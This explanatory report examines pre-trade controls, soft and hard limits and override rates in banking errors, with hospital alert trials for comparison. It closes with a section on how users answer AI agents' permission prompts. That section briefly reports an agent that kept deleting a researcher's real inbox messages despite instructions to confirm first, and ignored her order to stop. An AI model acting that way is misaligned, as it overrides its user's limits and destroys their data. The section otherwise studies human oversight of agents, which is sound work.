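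Even a basic monthly count by type of warning would have shown how often Delta One's traders got the familiar pop-up that one of them dismissed in November 2020. The bank would have learned from the count, rather than from a delayed hedge, that the pop-up was a problem.

### Limits that went up and stayed up

The price-move limit that Citigroup loosened before the 2022 error had been 5% since January 2015. The Electronic Execution desk raised it to 15% in March 2020, when COVID-19 made markets volatile. The change made sense then, because a share could easily move 5% in ordinary trading that month and every suspension delayed an order.

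The bank restored the 5% limit only on 5 May 2022, three days after the large error, which suggests nobody had a strong reason to keep it at 15%.

The desk that raised the limit also dealt with suspended orders. A loose limit saved the desk some work every day and rarely did harm, so it had little reason to tighten the limit again. An expiry date would have reversed the incentive, because the limit would have gone back to 5% unless somebody made the case for keeping it higher.

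Citigroup annually reviewed the controls that its policy required for electronic trading. The owner of each threshold had to justify it or propose a new one, and a separate risk team was supposed to challenge the answer. In 2022 an outside reviewer found that the previous year's review had missed an order-size threshold that the bank had recorded incorrectly, and that there was not always evidence that the risk team had challenged the owners. The bank's list of controls also left out the order management system's controls on price and average daily volume, so a reviewer working from the list would not have known to question them.

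Between January 2020 and February 2021, according to the PRA, equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum value in a system that sends price quotes to clients. Each change needed approval from a risk and compliance council, but the traders did not know this and never sought it. The control was supposed to block quotes above the maximum, but because the traders could change the maximum themselves, it was in practice closer to a soft limit.

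Only 31 of the changes raised the value, so the problem was probably less serious than the total suggests. The PRA does not describe the rest, but a change that lowers a maximum is usually harmless. If the traders had followed the rule, the council would have received about three requests every working day, nearly all of them unimportant, and might well have started approving them without reading them. If only increases had required approval, the council would have received about two requests a month, few enough to examine properly.

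Merrill Lynch set its limits too high from the start. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that the firm had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In one example from the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), the firm allowed single orders of up to 5 million shares in a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day. A trader could have added two zeros to an order for 40,000 shares, about half a day's trading, and stayed below the limit.

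Some of Merrill Lynch's other limits were as high as 25 million shares, and the firm cut these to 50,000 after the SEC began investigating. Citigroup cut its hard limit on a single order from US$2 billion to US$250 million after its error, and the PRA regards the size of that cut as evidence that the old limit was too high. This evidence is not conclusive, because a firm under investigation may overcorrect. But Merrill Lynch was able to cut its limits to one five-hundredth of their old level, so the old limits were probably giving it very little protection.

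According to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, senior managers of the business units chose the thresholds for Merrill Lynch's controls, and periodic reviews confirmed that the controls were working as expected. The reviews did not assess whether such high thresholds were effective. A limit of 25 million shares would pass such a review if it stopped an order for 26 million.

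Merrill Lynch already had evidence that its limits were failing. When a trade happens at an obviously wrong price, a broker can petition the exchange to cancel it as "clearly erroneous". Intercontinental Exchange's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) reports that the firm filed more than 200 of these petitions between July 2011 and October 2014, more than one a week. Its staff had to prepare each petition, so the firm could have traced the errors to the limits that let them through.

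Lower size limits would not have solved the whole problem. In May 2013 a Merrill Lynch trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko less than a minute before the market closed. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck, so he or she sent another for 150,000 shares and set the algorithm to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent.

The first order was about 12% of average daily volume, and the two together were less than 17%. Both would have passed the 30% soft limit that Citigroup used. A limit of 50,000 shares would have stopped them, but it would also stop many ordinary orders in a stock that trades more than 3 million shares a day. The main problem was how little time was left to sell the shares, which a size limit does not measure.

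### Blocks that staff lifted at Goldman Sachs

Before the market opened on 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned orders that should have stayed inside the bank into live orders, all priced at $1. The SEC (2015) says that about 16,000 of them went to exchanges in less than an hour. The bank's circuit breakers, which cut off outgoing options orders when the system sent messages too fast, blocked messages as designed, but an employee lifted several of the blocks.

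Goldman staff repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and during the first two minutes of trading, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the opening. Goldman could have lost US$500 million, but exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, and it lost about US$38 million.

The employee worked in Mission Control, a unit that monitored the bank's trading systems. *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (The Star, 2015) reports that he believed he had the authority to lift the blocks and that no one objected. Colleagues who see someone confidently lift a block may assume he knows what he is doing, so their silence is a much weaker check than explicit approval. The SEC found that Goldman had not properly distributed its policies on the circuit breakers and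 that the employees responsible did not fully understand them. Mizuho had a similar problem with its unread manual.

It is hard to judge how careless the employee was, because the SEC did not state in its announcement how often the circuit breakers had tripped before. Circuit breakers that measure only message speed can trip on a busy morning even when every order is correct. If these had often done so, lifting them may have become routine.

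Even so, several blocks in a row should have raised more suspicion than one. A separate alert for repeated warnings, as ESMA advises, would have helped if it had gone to someone outside the unit lifting the blocks.

Goldman's price checks were also a weak point, because they were much looser before the market opened than during normal trading hours. The SEC found that limits like those used in normal hours would have caught thousands of the $1 orders, whatever the staff did with the circuit breakers.

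### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a US broker, lost more than US$460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. A software fault caused the loss, not a fat-finger error, but the firm had received messages about the fault for an hour and a half before the market opened.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how a technician installing new code missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. When 212 customer orders reached the server, Power Peg kept sending new orders to the market without recording that it had already filled the originals, and it made over 4 million trades.

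Between about 8:01 that morning and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails reporting the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to work out what had gone wrong.

The SEC says that building these messages into Knight's monitoring "could have prevented" the losses. Its caution is reasonable, because somebody who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg years earlier might have misread "Power Peg disabled" as good news. The number of emails was a better clue than their wording, since 97 error messages on the first morning of a new program warranted a phone call, but Knight would have needed to assign somebody to watch for them.

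The emails could also have helped after the market opened, when staff knew something was wrong but not where. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. An email that named Power Peg might have stopped them.

Senior staff at Knight noticed a large position building up in one account as soon as the market opened. Their monitoring screen gave no automatic alerts and did not display limits, so they had to remember each account's limit. The limit on this account was US$2 million. Knight ended up with about US$6.65 billion in unwanted positions.

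Knight had an earlier chance to look for gaps of this kind in October 2011, when one of its desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly US$7.5 million. The firm changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The SEC criticized Knight for fixing only the exact problem that had occurred.

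Citigroup assigned staff to monitor alerts, but the arrangements were loose. Until at least May 2018, they worked through alerts one after another because the software did not rank them by order value or urgency. The bank recognized the need for a ranking after it lost US$2.7 million that month. In 2022 the PRA found only "a general understanding" that the Electronic Execution desk would take over when the usual team was away. Even with that understanding, the covering staff might not know what to do when 284 alerts appear.

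### What an override rate can show

To find problems like these before an expensive error, a firm needs a record of every warning. The record should include the rule that triggered it, the trader who saw it, how long the trader took to answer, what the answer was, and whether the order later turned out to be wrong. The simplest measure to calculate from this is the override rate:

override rate = warnings overridden / warnings shown

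A high override rate can mean that traders are careless or that the threshold is bad, and you can't tell which from the rate alone. In the invented example from earlier, one warning in every 212 is real. A trader who reads every warning and judges each one correctly would override 211 of the 212, or 99.5%, while a trader who clicks through everything would override 100%.

With so few real errors, that difference can easily disappear. The trader averages about 1.2 real warnings a quarter, so there is roughly a 30% chance of getting none in a given quarter. In that case, even the perfectly careful trader also overrides 100% of warnings.

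The override rate is more useful when broken down by trader and by rule. If everyone on a desk overrides the same rule almost every time, the threshold is the first thing to check. If one trader overrides far more often than colleagues who get the same warnings on similar orders, the trader is more likely to be the problem. The traders compared must have similar jobs, because one who handles unusually large client orders will have good reason to override size warnings more often.

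The next table uses invented figures for three rules with the same override rate.

| | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings in a year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Warnings overridden | 4,900 (98%) | 4,900 (98%) | 4,900 (98%) |
| Typical time to answer | 8 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| Real errors that traders stopped | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| Real errors that traders overrode | 0 | 30 | 0 |

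Rules A and B produce equally good warnings, because each finds 40 real errors. Traders read Rule A's warnings and catch all 40, but they click through Rule B's and miss 30. Rule C found no errors in 5,000 warnings, so its threshold is probably far too tight. Traders lose little by answering its warnings in one second, but they may bring that habit to Rule B.

The share of overrides later found wrong can also mislead. For Rule B it is only 0.6% (30 out of 4,900), even though traders let three quarters of the real errors through. A firm should therefore compare the number of errors traders let through with the number they stopped.

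### When the threshold and its users are both at fault

A different Goldman Sachs case shows how a bad threshold and careless approvals can occur together. It concerned short selling (selling borrowed shares) rather than fat-finger errors. Before a short sale, a US broker must have reasonable grounds to believe it can borrow the shares. Clients asked Goldman to confirm this, and software granted most requests from a list of shares that lenders had reported as available that morning. Once the software counted the listed shares as used up, it sent further requests to a team of ten to twelve people.

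At the peak, the team received more than 20,000 requests a day. The SEC's *In the Matter of Goldman, Sachs & Co* (2016) found that the team approved about 98% of them with the F3 key, which made the software grant them from the same list it had just treated as used up. Employees could approve thousands of requests at once with a single keystroke. One employee approved more than 5,486 in 35 minutes, or about 2.6 a second.

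The threshold was clearly poor, because whenever the software granted a request, it subtracted all the requested shares from the list, although Goldman knew that clients used only a small fraction of them. The team believed the software was too restrictive, and Goldman's low rate of failed deliveries gave some support to that belief. The bank recognized in early 2011 that the software was sending the team more requests than the team could handle. By mid-2013 it had replaced the software with a version that sent far fewer.

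The team also carelessly used the F3 key to approve about 488 requests a day for shares on an official list of those with many failed deliveries. These were the shares Goldman was least likely to be able to borrow, and a general belief that the software was cautious was a poor reason to approve the requests. The team would have done much better to approve the easy requests in bulk and spend the time saved checking these 488.

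Goldman's log made the habit hard to spot because it recorded the source of the shares as "autolocate" whether the software had granted a request by itself or an employee had pressed F3. A reviewer who looked only at that entry would have thought the software was handling requests that it had referred to employees.

### Speed, samples and silence

Response times are useful because a firm has them for every warning, long before it learns which orders were wrong. A one-second response is strong evidence that the trader did not read a long message. It is weaker evidence that they did not read a short one, because a trader who has just discussed a large order with the client may recognize the warning at once and override it correctly. A slow response is also weak evidence that the trader considered the warning, since they may have been on the phone. If a firm sets a minimum response time, traders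 will probably learn to wait before clicking, and response times will no longer help show who read the warning.

Finding out which overrides were wrong takes more work. Client complaints, corrected trades and petitions to exchanges record only the errors that somebody noticed. To find the rest, a firm can pick overrides at random and compare each order with the client's original instruction.

The samples have to be fairly large. If a reviewer checks 300 overrides and finds no errors, the firm can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its overrides are wrong. For Rule B in the table, a sample of 300 would contain about two errors on average, and roughly one sample in six would contain none. It makes sense to check every override on very large orders and sample the rest.

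A firm should also investigate a rule that stops producing warnings. In May 2021, a bug let a Citigroup system produce more than a million child orders. The bug had switched off the duplicate check four months earlier, but the bank did not notice until an exchange spotted the abnormal orders. According to the PRA, the bank's monitoring staff received no notifications because the control that should have sent them was off. Tracking the override rate would not have revealed the problem, because a rule that produces no warnings has no overrides. A firm also has to count the warnings from each rule and occasionally send a test order that should trigger one.

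## Hard limits, what regulators require and what blocking costs

A hard limit stops an order whether or not anyone reads a warning, while reviewing overrides can prevent later errors only after the first order has traded. Regulators in the US, the EU and the UK expect firms to block erroneous orders, but mostly let each firm set its own limits. A limit high enough to avoid blocking genuine orders also lets some very large errors through.

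### When a firm may send an order it has blocked

In the US, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, covers brokers with direct access to exchanges and other trading venues. To prevent erroneous orders, these brokers must reject any that exceed appropriate limits on price or size or that appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule.

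The rule does not distinguish between soft and hard limits. But if a trader can click past a warning, the broker has not rejected the order, so on a plain reading a soft limit alone is not enough. The word "appropriate" is more open to interpretation. Merrill Lynch had hard limits, but the SEC penalized the firm for setting them too high.

The EU's rules are in RTS 6, a set of technical standards for firms that trade by algorithm. Article 15 requires these firms to block or cancel orders that exceed limits on price, value or volume, and to cap the number of messages they send to an exchange. A firm may still send an order it has blocked, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. Its risk management function must verify the order and a designated person must authorize it, so traders cannot override a block on their own.

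ESMA narrows the exception in its 2026 briefing, which, unlike Article 15, is not binding. It asks the firm to review the limit itself first and to involve risk management and compliance in any change. A risk manager's agreement that the order looks genuine would not be enough. A proper review takes time that a client with an urgent order may not have, so firms will be tempted to treat the risk manager's quick look as the review.

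Article 15 applies only to algorithmic trading, so it does not cover every fat-finger error. Under ESMA's broad definition, trading is algorithmic if software decides how to split an order or when to send the pieces, even if a trader confirms every order first. Citigroup's hand-typed basket would count because it went to an execution algorithm. The definition would exclude an order that a trader types in full and a simple router passes to the exchange unchanged, much as happened with the J-Com order. ESMA still expects firms to have controls on such orders under their general duty to manage risk, and considers it best practice to apply Article 15 to them too.

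The UK PRA's rules are much shorter. As the PRA quotes them in its Citigroup notice, a firm's trading systems must have "appropriate trading thresholds and limits" and must prevent the sending of erroneous orders. The rules do not mention overrides. The PRA's Supervisory Statement 5/18, from June 2018, adds expectations about governance, approval, testing, record-keeping and risk controls for algorithms. In August 2020 the PRA also wrote to firms about the importance of automated "hard / soft blocks" on large trades, without specifying when a soft block would be enough.

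The PRA was clearer when it fined Citigroup. It expects systems for entering trades to have suitable hard limits, and Linklaters reads the two UK notices as calling for four:

- the total value of a basket
- the value of each order
- each order's share of average daily volume
- the distance between an order's price and the target price

Linklaters considers this more prescriptive than the regulators' earlier guidance. According to 11KBW (2024), a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the PRA, the case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules. The list comes from one settled case about one trading desk, so a firm with a different business could argue that it needs other limits, but it would be hard to defend having no limit on the value of a basket.

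| Rule or guidance | What happens to an order over the limit | Who can send it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | The broker must reject it | The rule sets no procedure |
| EU RTS 6, Article 15 | The firm must block or cancel it | A designated person, after risk management verifies it |
| PRA algorithmic trading rules | The firm must prevent it if it is erroneous | The rules set no procedure |
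| ESMA's guidance on soft limits | The trader and monitoring staff get a warning | The trader |

### What supervisors found in 2025 and 2026

The ESMA briefing came out of a 2024 review by national regulators across the EU, which followed the flash crash in Nordic markets that coincided with Citigroup's order. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025), most firms had built checks into their trading, but they set them up and managed them differently, and not always robustly.

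ESMA strongly recommends soft limits but does not consider them mandatory. It wants firms to set them below the hard limits, ideally with risk management and compliance involved. But it accepts that a firm may leave the level to the trading desk or even to individual traders, provided it trains them. This weakens the guidance, because a trader who is tired of warnings can raise the threshold until the warnings stop, and the firm's records would then show no overrides.

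ESMA also expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the counts when they revise their limits. Firms could then spot limits that trigger constantly or never. But the counts don't include what traders did after each warning, so a firm could follow this advice and still not know its override rate.

The UK's latest review, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), covered ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money. All ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly defined or documented who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff had a weak understanding of how they worked.

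The FCA asked two firms to attest that they would make progress on the problems it found, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request.

The FCA published no findings about soft limits or overrides in this review. The review covered firms whose algorithms trade for them, so there may have been few warnings for anyone to override. The good results are therefore little evidence about the screens on a bank's trading desk, where people still type in client orders.

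### The limits Citigroup added

The main gap the regulators found at Citigroup's London desk was the lack of a hard limit on the value of a basket. The bank closed this gap within two weeks, and the FCA describes the changes to the order management system.

| Hard limit in London | On 2 May 2022 | After the error | Date changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a basket | None | US$4 billion | 13 May |
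| Value of one order | US$2 billion | US$250 million | 5 May |
| Share of average daily volume, for orders sent to the algorithm | None | 95% | 13 May |

London seems to have copied the basket limit from the New York desk, which had used one since 2013. The FCA does not explain why US$4 billion was right for either desk, and it is high for a desk with a soft basket limit of US$100 million. None of the changes the FCA lists concerned the warning window, so traders may still have faced the same crowded list when an order exceeded only the soft limits.

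### The errors that a US$4 billion limit lets through

The trader in 2022 meant to sell US$58 million of shares. A US$4 billion limit is about 69 times that amount, so it would not stop an error that multiplied the basket's value by less than 69. The next table applies the basket-value limits to several errors the trader could have made when entering that order.

| Error | Value of the basket | Multiple of the intended value | Basket limits exceeded |
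|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase entered as a sale, or the reverse | US$58 million | 1 | None |
| Two digits swapped | US$85 million | 1.5 | None |
| One extra zero | US$580 million | 10 | Soft |
| Two extra zeros | US$5.8 billion | 100 | Soft and hard |
| Value typed in the units field | US$444 billion | About 7,700 | Soft and hard |

The extra zero matters most here because it is an easy mistake to make and causes a large error. The other two new limits would probably not catch it. One order in a US$580 million basket would reach the US$250 million limit only if a single company made up 43% of the basket, which is implausible in an index of about 350 companies.

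The limit on average daily volume would do little better. With the extra zero, the average order would be worth about US$1.7 million. That would reach 95% of daily volume only if a company's shares traded less than about US$1.75 million a day, and shares in a major European index usually trade far more. Orders for the biggest companies would be much larger than average, but those companies' shares also trade the most.

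If one or two orders broke a hard limit, the trader could still send the others, as in 2022. Only the limit on basket value stops the whole basket, so with one extra zero, the US$100 million soft limit would be the main defence. If market data were missing that day, the warning might again appear without the basket's total value.

The extra zero would do less immediate damage than the 2022 error but would be harder to notice. If the algorithm had sold US$580 million evenly over the seven and a half hours left in the trading day, it would have sold about US$13 million by 09:07, when Citigroup's trader opened the risk system and found the US$444 billion basket. The trader expected to see an exposure of US$1.075 billion and would have seen about US$1.06 billion, so the same check would not have exposed the extra zero.

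At that pace the trader would have several hours to find the mistake before most of the shares were sold. But if nobody looked again, a basket just under the US$4 billion limit could trade in full, and Citigroup would sell nearly three times as much as it did in 2022.

A fixed limit also protects small orders less than large ones. If an error multiplies an order by k, a limit H stops it only when the intended order was larger than:

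H / k

A US$4 billion limit blocks an order with one extra zero only if the intended basket was worth more than US$400 million, and an order with two extra zeros only if it was worth more than US$40 million. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk sent a basket worth US$12.5 million. With two extra zeros it would have been worth US$1.25 billion, well within the new limit.

Lowering the limit to US$500 million would catch an extra zero on the US$58 million order but would still miss one on the US$12.5 million order. It could also block genuine hedges, since the client's trade on 2 May was worth more than US$1 billion. Separate limits for different traders or types of order would work better than a single limit for the desk. A trader who normally sends baskets of US$10 million to US$60 million could have a hard limit of US$200 million and would have to ask the risk team to raise it before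 hedging an unusually large client trade.

### What happens to genuine orders

When a hard limit blocks a genuine order, staff still have to execute it for the client some other way, often with little time. An exchange's order limit contributed to Citigroup's loss in May 2018 because staff resubmitted only part of a blocked order in time.

Citigroup responded by making the limit less disruptive. According to the PRA, the bank changed its algorithmic system to check orders against each exchange's limits and avoid breaching them. It also required traders to get advance approval from a senior head of desk before sending orders with no price limit. The PRA criticized the bank for lacking software that could recognize an oversized order and split it into acceptable pieces.

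This seems to conflict with ESMA's guidance that traders should not split a blocked order to get round a hard limit, but the two cases differ in whether the firm has already checked the whole order. The exchange's limit applied to each order it received, so splitting a genuine order that had passed the bank's own checks did no harm. If a trader splits an order because the bank's own limit blocked it, nobody has checked the total. Software that splits orders automatically should therefore check the whole order first, or the limit will be useless.

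People can also switch to a system with weaker limits. Mizuho's staff did this when a limit stopped them from buying back the J-Com shares quickly. They had good reason, but a trader could do the same with an erroneous order. At Citigroup before the 2022 error, if the 95% limit on daily volume blocked an order to the router, the trader could have sent it through the algorithm instead, with only a soft warning. The regulators do not report that anyone did so, and the bank closed this gap on 13 May.

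The most lasting way around a limit is to raise it, as Citigroup did with its limit on price moves in March 2020. Complaints about blocked orders create steady pressure to raise limits. Linklaters concludes from the Citigroup case that trading staff should need authorization from an independent risk or compliance team to relax a limit, and that ideally the software should enforce this.

Independent approval does not help if the limit is too tight for current conditions and the risk team is slow to respond. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to update limits during the trading day as conditions change, where they can. A price limit that widened automatically in March 2020 would also have narrowed when markets calmed. But a limit based on recent prices could also widen during a disorderly fall caused by the firm's own error.

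### A randomized trial of a drug alert

The trading cases show that blocking orders has drawbacks, but not how often a hard limit does more good than harm. Hospitals offer better evidence because researchers have randomly assigned staff to different kinds of alert. The best-known trial is reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010).

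Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians either to usual practice or to an alert that almost completely blocked them from ordering warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taking the two together can cause dangerous bleeding. They counted it as a success if ten minutes passed without the clinician reordering the drug that had triggered the alert.

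| | Usual practice | Nearly hard stop |
|---|---|---|
| Times a clinician ordered the combination | 148 | 194 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 20 (13.5%) | 111 (57.2%) |

The alert changed clinicians' behavior far more than most warnings do, but the trial ended early because the alert delayed treatment for four patients. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, delays that can be serious for someone with an infection or at risk of a clot.

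At the other group's success rate, about 26 of the 194 cases in the alert group would have been successes, so the alert accounted for about 85 more, or about 21 for every patient whose treatment it delayed. Whether that benefit justified the delays depends on how many of those 85 drug combinations would have hurt someone. The trial can't show this because it measured success by what clinicians ordered. Some patients need both drugs, and a doctor can manage the risk by monitoring their blood closely.

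Strom and colleagues ran another trial at about the same time, testing a warning that clinicians could override. It appeared when they prescribed warfarin with a common type of painkiller, and they had to respond before continuing. They dropped the order in 25% of cases, compared with 28% for a standard commercial alert that needed no response, so requiring a response made no clear difference. Blocking the order had a large effect in the other trial, but the two trials involved different drugs and don't directly compare soft and hard limits.

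Later research has been more favourable to blocking, though with the same reservations. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the research on these alerts. Most of the studies it covered reported that hard stops improved care or the way staff delivered it. The few that compared hard stops with soft ones mostly favoured the hard ones. But the review also found cases of delayed care and of staff avoiding the tasks that triggered the alerts. It concluded that hospitals should use hard stops sparingly and keep asking staff how well the stops are working.

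The drug combination in the trial was dangerous but sometimes right, much like an order for 40% of a stock's daily volume. The trial is therefore a reason for caution about blocking such orders, but not about blocking an order to sell more shares than a company has issued, which hardly any client could want.

### How tight a hard limit should be

The case for tight hard limits is that soft ones fail when they are most needed. Citigroup's trader overrode hundreds of soft warnings, but the hard limits automatically blocked more than half the value of the basket. They worked regardless of the trader's confidence, the pressure to hedge or the design of the warning window.

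These examples come from disasters, so they leave out the days when traders correctly overrode a warning and the client got a good price. That omission mostly weakens the case for tight limits on ordinary orders, and there is still little reason to let one trader sell US$444 billion of shares at their own discretion.

They also argue that the trader has information the software lacks, such as a client's phone call or a planned transfer between banks. This is true, and it is the best reason to let somebody release a blocked order, but it is a weaker reason to let the trader do it alone, because a trader who has made an error is the person most convinced that the order is right. Someone in the risk team can phone the client or read the instruction, and has less reason to hurry.

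Whether a particular limit should be hard or soft can be put as a rough calculation. It needs four numbers:

- k, the number of genuine orders the limit stops for each real error
- m, the share of real errors that traders would override if the limit were soft
- L, the average loss from an error that gets through
- c, the average cost of blocking a genuine order

A hard limit is better than a soft one when:

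m × L > k × c

At the invented trading desk from earlier, 211 of every 212 warnings are false. Suppose traders would override the warnings on half of the real errors, and blocking a genuine order costs US$1,000. Making the limit hard is then worthwhile only if the average error would cost more than US$422,000. If the firm raised the limit until it stopped two genuine orders for each error, that figure would fall to US$4,000. A higher limit also catches larger errors, which tend to cost more. Both effects favour making the highest limits hard and leaving the lower ones soft.

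The calculation is less reliable when markets are volatile. Genuine orders look more unusual, which raises k, and each delay costs more, which raises c. But the losses from a real error can also rise, because the price moves further when there are few buyers. A firm that relaxes a limit in a crisis because blocking has become expensive may do so when errors are also most expensive.

Citigroup's new hard limit on a basket was 40 times the soft limit, and only the trader's judgment governed orders between the two. A firm could add a middle limit of, say, US$500 million, above which a trader needs a release from the risk team. That would catch the extra zero on the US$58 million order, and a genuine basket of US$600 million could still go out after a phone call.

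This works only if the risk team gets few enough requests to examine each one. Otherwise its staff may start approving them in bulk, as Goldman's stock lending team did. If the desk sends 20 baskets a day and one in 100 exceeds the middle limit, the risk team gets about one request a week. If the limit is so low that one in four exceeds it, the team gets five a day from this desk, plus those from the other desks it covers.

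## How people answer an AI agent's requests for approval

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. A permission prompt asks a person to approve an action before the agent carries it out. A programmer working with an agent can get dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, while a risk team that releases blocked orders might get a few requests. Most permission prompts appear because of the type of action, whether or not anything is wrong, whereas a soft limit responds to an unusual order.

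### From the proposed action to the answer

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a well-documented example. Suppose a programmer asks it to work out why a program won't install. It reads a few files and then proposes the command "python3 setup.py", which starts an installation script.

Before a command runs, a rule determines whether Claude Code asks the programmer for approval. Claude Code doesn't ask before reading files or searching text, because these actions change nothing. Under the manual settings in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it asks before every change to a file and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), except for a few safe commands, such as one that displays a file.

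The programmer then sees the command and has to work out what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files, gives this command as an example of an uninformative prompt. The command looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains. The programmer would have to open the script to know what it does, however carefully they read the prompt.

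The answer can cover far more than the action on the screen.

| Answer or setting | What can run later without a prompt |
|---|---|
| Approve once | Nothing more |
| Approve and don't ask again | Later commands of the same kind |
| A rule that allows any Python program | In practice, almost any command |
| Bypass mode | Everything |

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in usability, transparency and user control. If a product offers little between approving each action and approving nearly all of them, a user who is tired of prompts will probably choose a very broad rule.

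In August 2026 Anthropic changed the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions from manual approval to review by software. Manual approval returns if the software blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Most of the evidence below concerns manual approval.

Some trading agents also ask for approval before they trade. In May 2026 the US broker Robinhood announced that customers could connect an AI agent to a separate account and have it trade shares. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* says that customers can review what the agent is about to do, but that an agent told to act without approval can trade without confirmation. According to Finder, a financial comparison site, approvals are on by default for the agents inside Robinhood's own app.

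InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* reports that customers get a notification each time an agent trades. These notifications are like the information alerts at Citigroup, but they arrive after the trade. The agent's separate account protects customers more, since the agent can use only the money they have deposited there.

Telling an agent to ask first is a weaker safeguard than using software that makes it ask. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. If a trading agent asks for approval only because the customer told it to, the customer has no guarantee of seeing a prompt.

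The person who answers may also not have set the task. Microsoft lets customers name a supervisor whom its computer-using agent asks for confirmation. The supervisor may have to judge an action without knowing exactly what the agent was supposed to do.

### Approval rates in Claude Code

Anthropic has published several of its own figures on how people answer Claude Code's prompts. The latest appeared in its announcement of the new default, so the company had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

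Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that users accepted 93% of prompts. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97% and also reports some data on users' settings.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users rejected | 3% |
| Plans that users rejected | 39% |
| Active users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
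| Users who had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | 25% |

At least 48% of the people who had written one of these rules had allowed either every shell command or any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers the two essentially equivalent. The 97% excludes every action that ran without a prompt, so it describes only the people who still saw prompts and the actions they had not already exempted.

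Anthropic thinks such a high approval rate suggests many users are clicking reflexively. It contrasts the 3% rejection rate with the 39% of plans that users reject. The contrast shows that people do say no within the same product, but it does not prove that they read commands less carefully than plans. A plan is easier to disagree with than a command, since a user may simply prefer another approach.

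A high approval rate, like a high override rate, may be justified, because most prompts may deserve approval. Two other figures suggest that bad requests are uncommon. Anthropic says that prompts fell by 84% once it confined the agent to a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work without asking (InfoQ, 2026). This suggests that most of the earlier prompts concerned actions within those limits. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the service Anthropic sells to other developers appeared to be irreversible. However, one of Anthropic's models made that classification, and an action can be harmful without being irreversible.

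Even a 3% rejection rate is not negligible. A programmer who answers 100 prompts a day would reject about three, so at least some users are reading some of the requests.

### What changes with experience

Anthropic's study of autonomy also compared new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

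The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that experienced users had moved from approving each action to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary.

This is plausible, but the figures don't show that the new kind of supervision is as good as the old. People who have turned prompts off can't reject an action at the prompt, so they can object only by interrupting. Interruptions would therefore rise even if people objected to fewer actions overall. The Decoder was less impressed by the increase and commented that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

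In 32% of interruptions, the user wanted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some of those corrections may have prevented damage, but none of the common reasons Anthropic lists is specifically about stopping a harmful action.

Another possibility is that the experienced users, who used the agent heavily, trusted it more than most programmers from the start. The study covered only accounts opened after 19 September 2025 and appeared five months later, so users had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750.

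Approval is only one way of checking an agent's work. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers also set limits in advance, planned the work with the agent, watched it in progress and reviewed the result. A developer who approves a command without reading it may have examined the plan closely or may intend to read the finished code.

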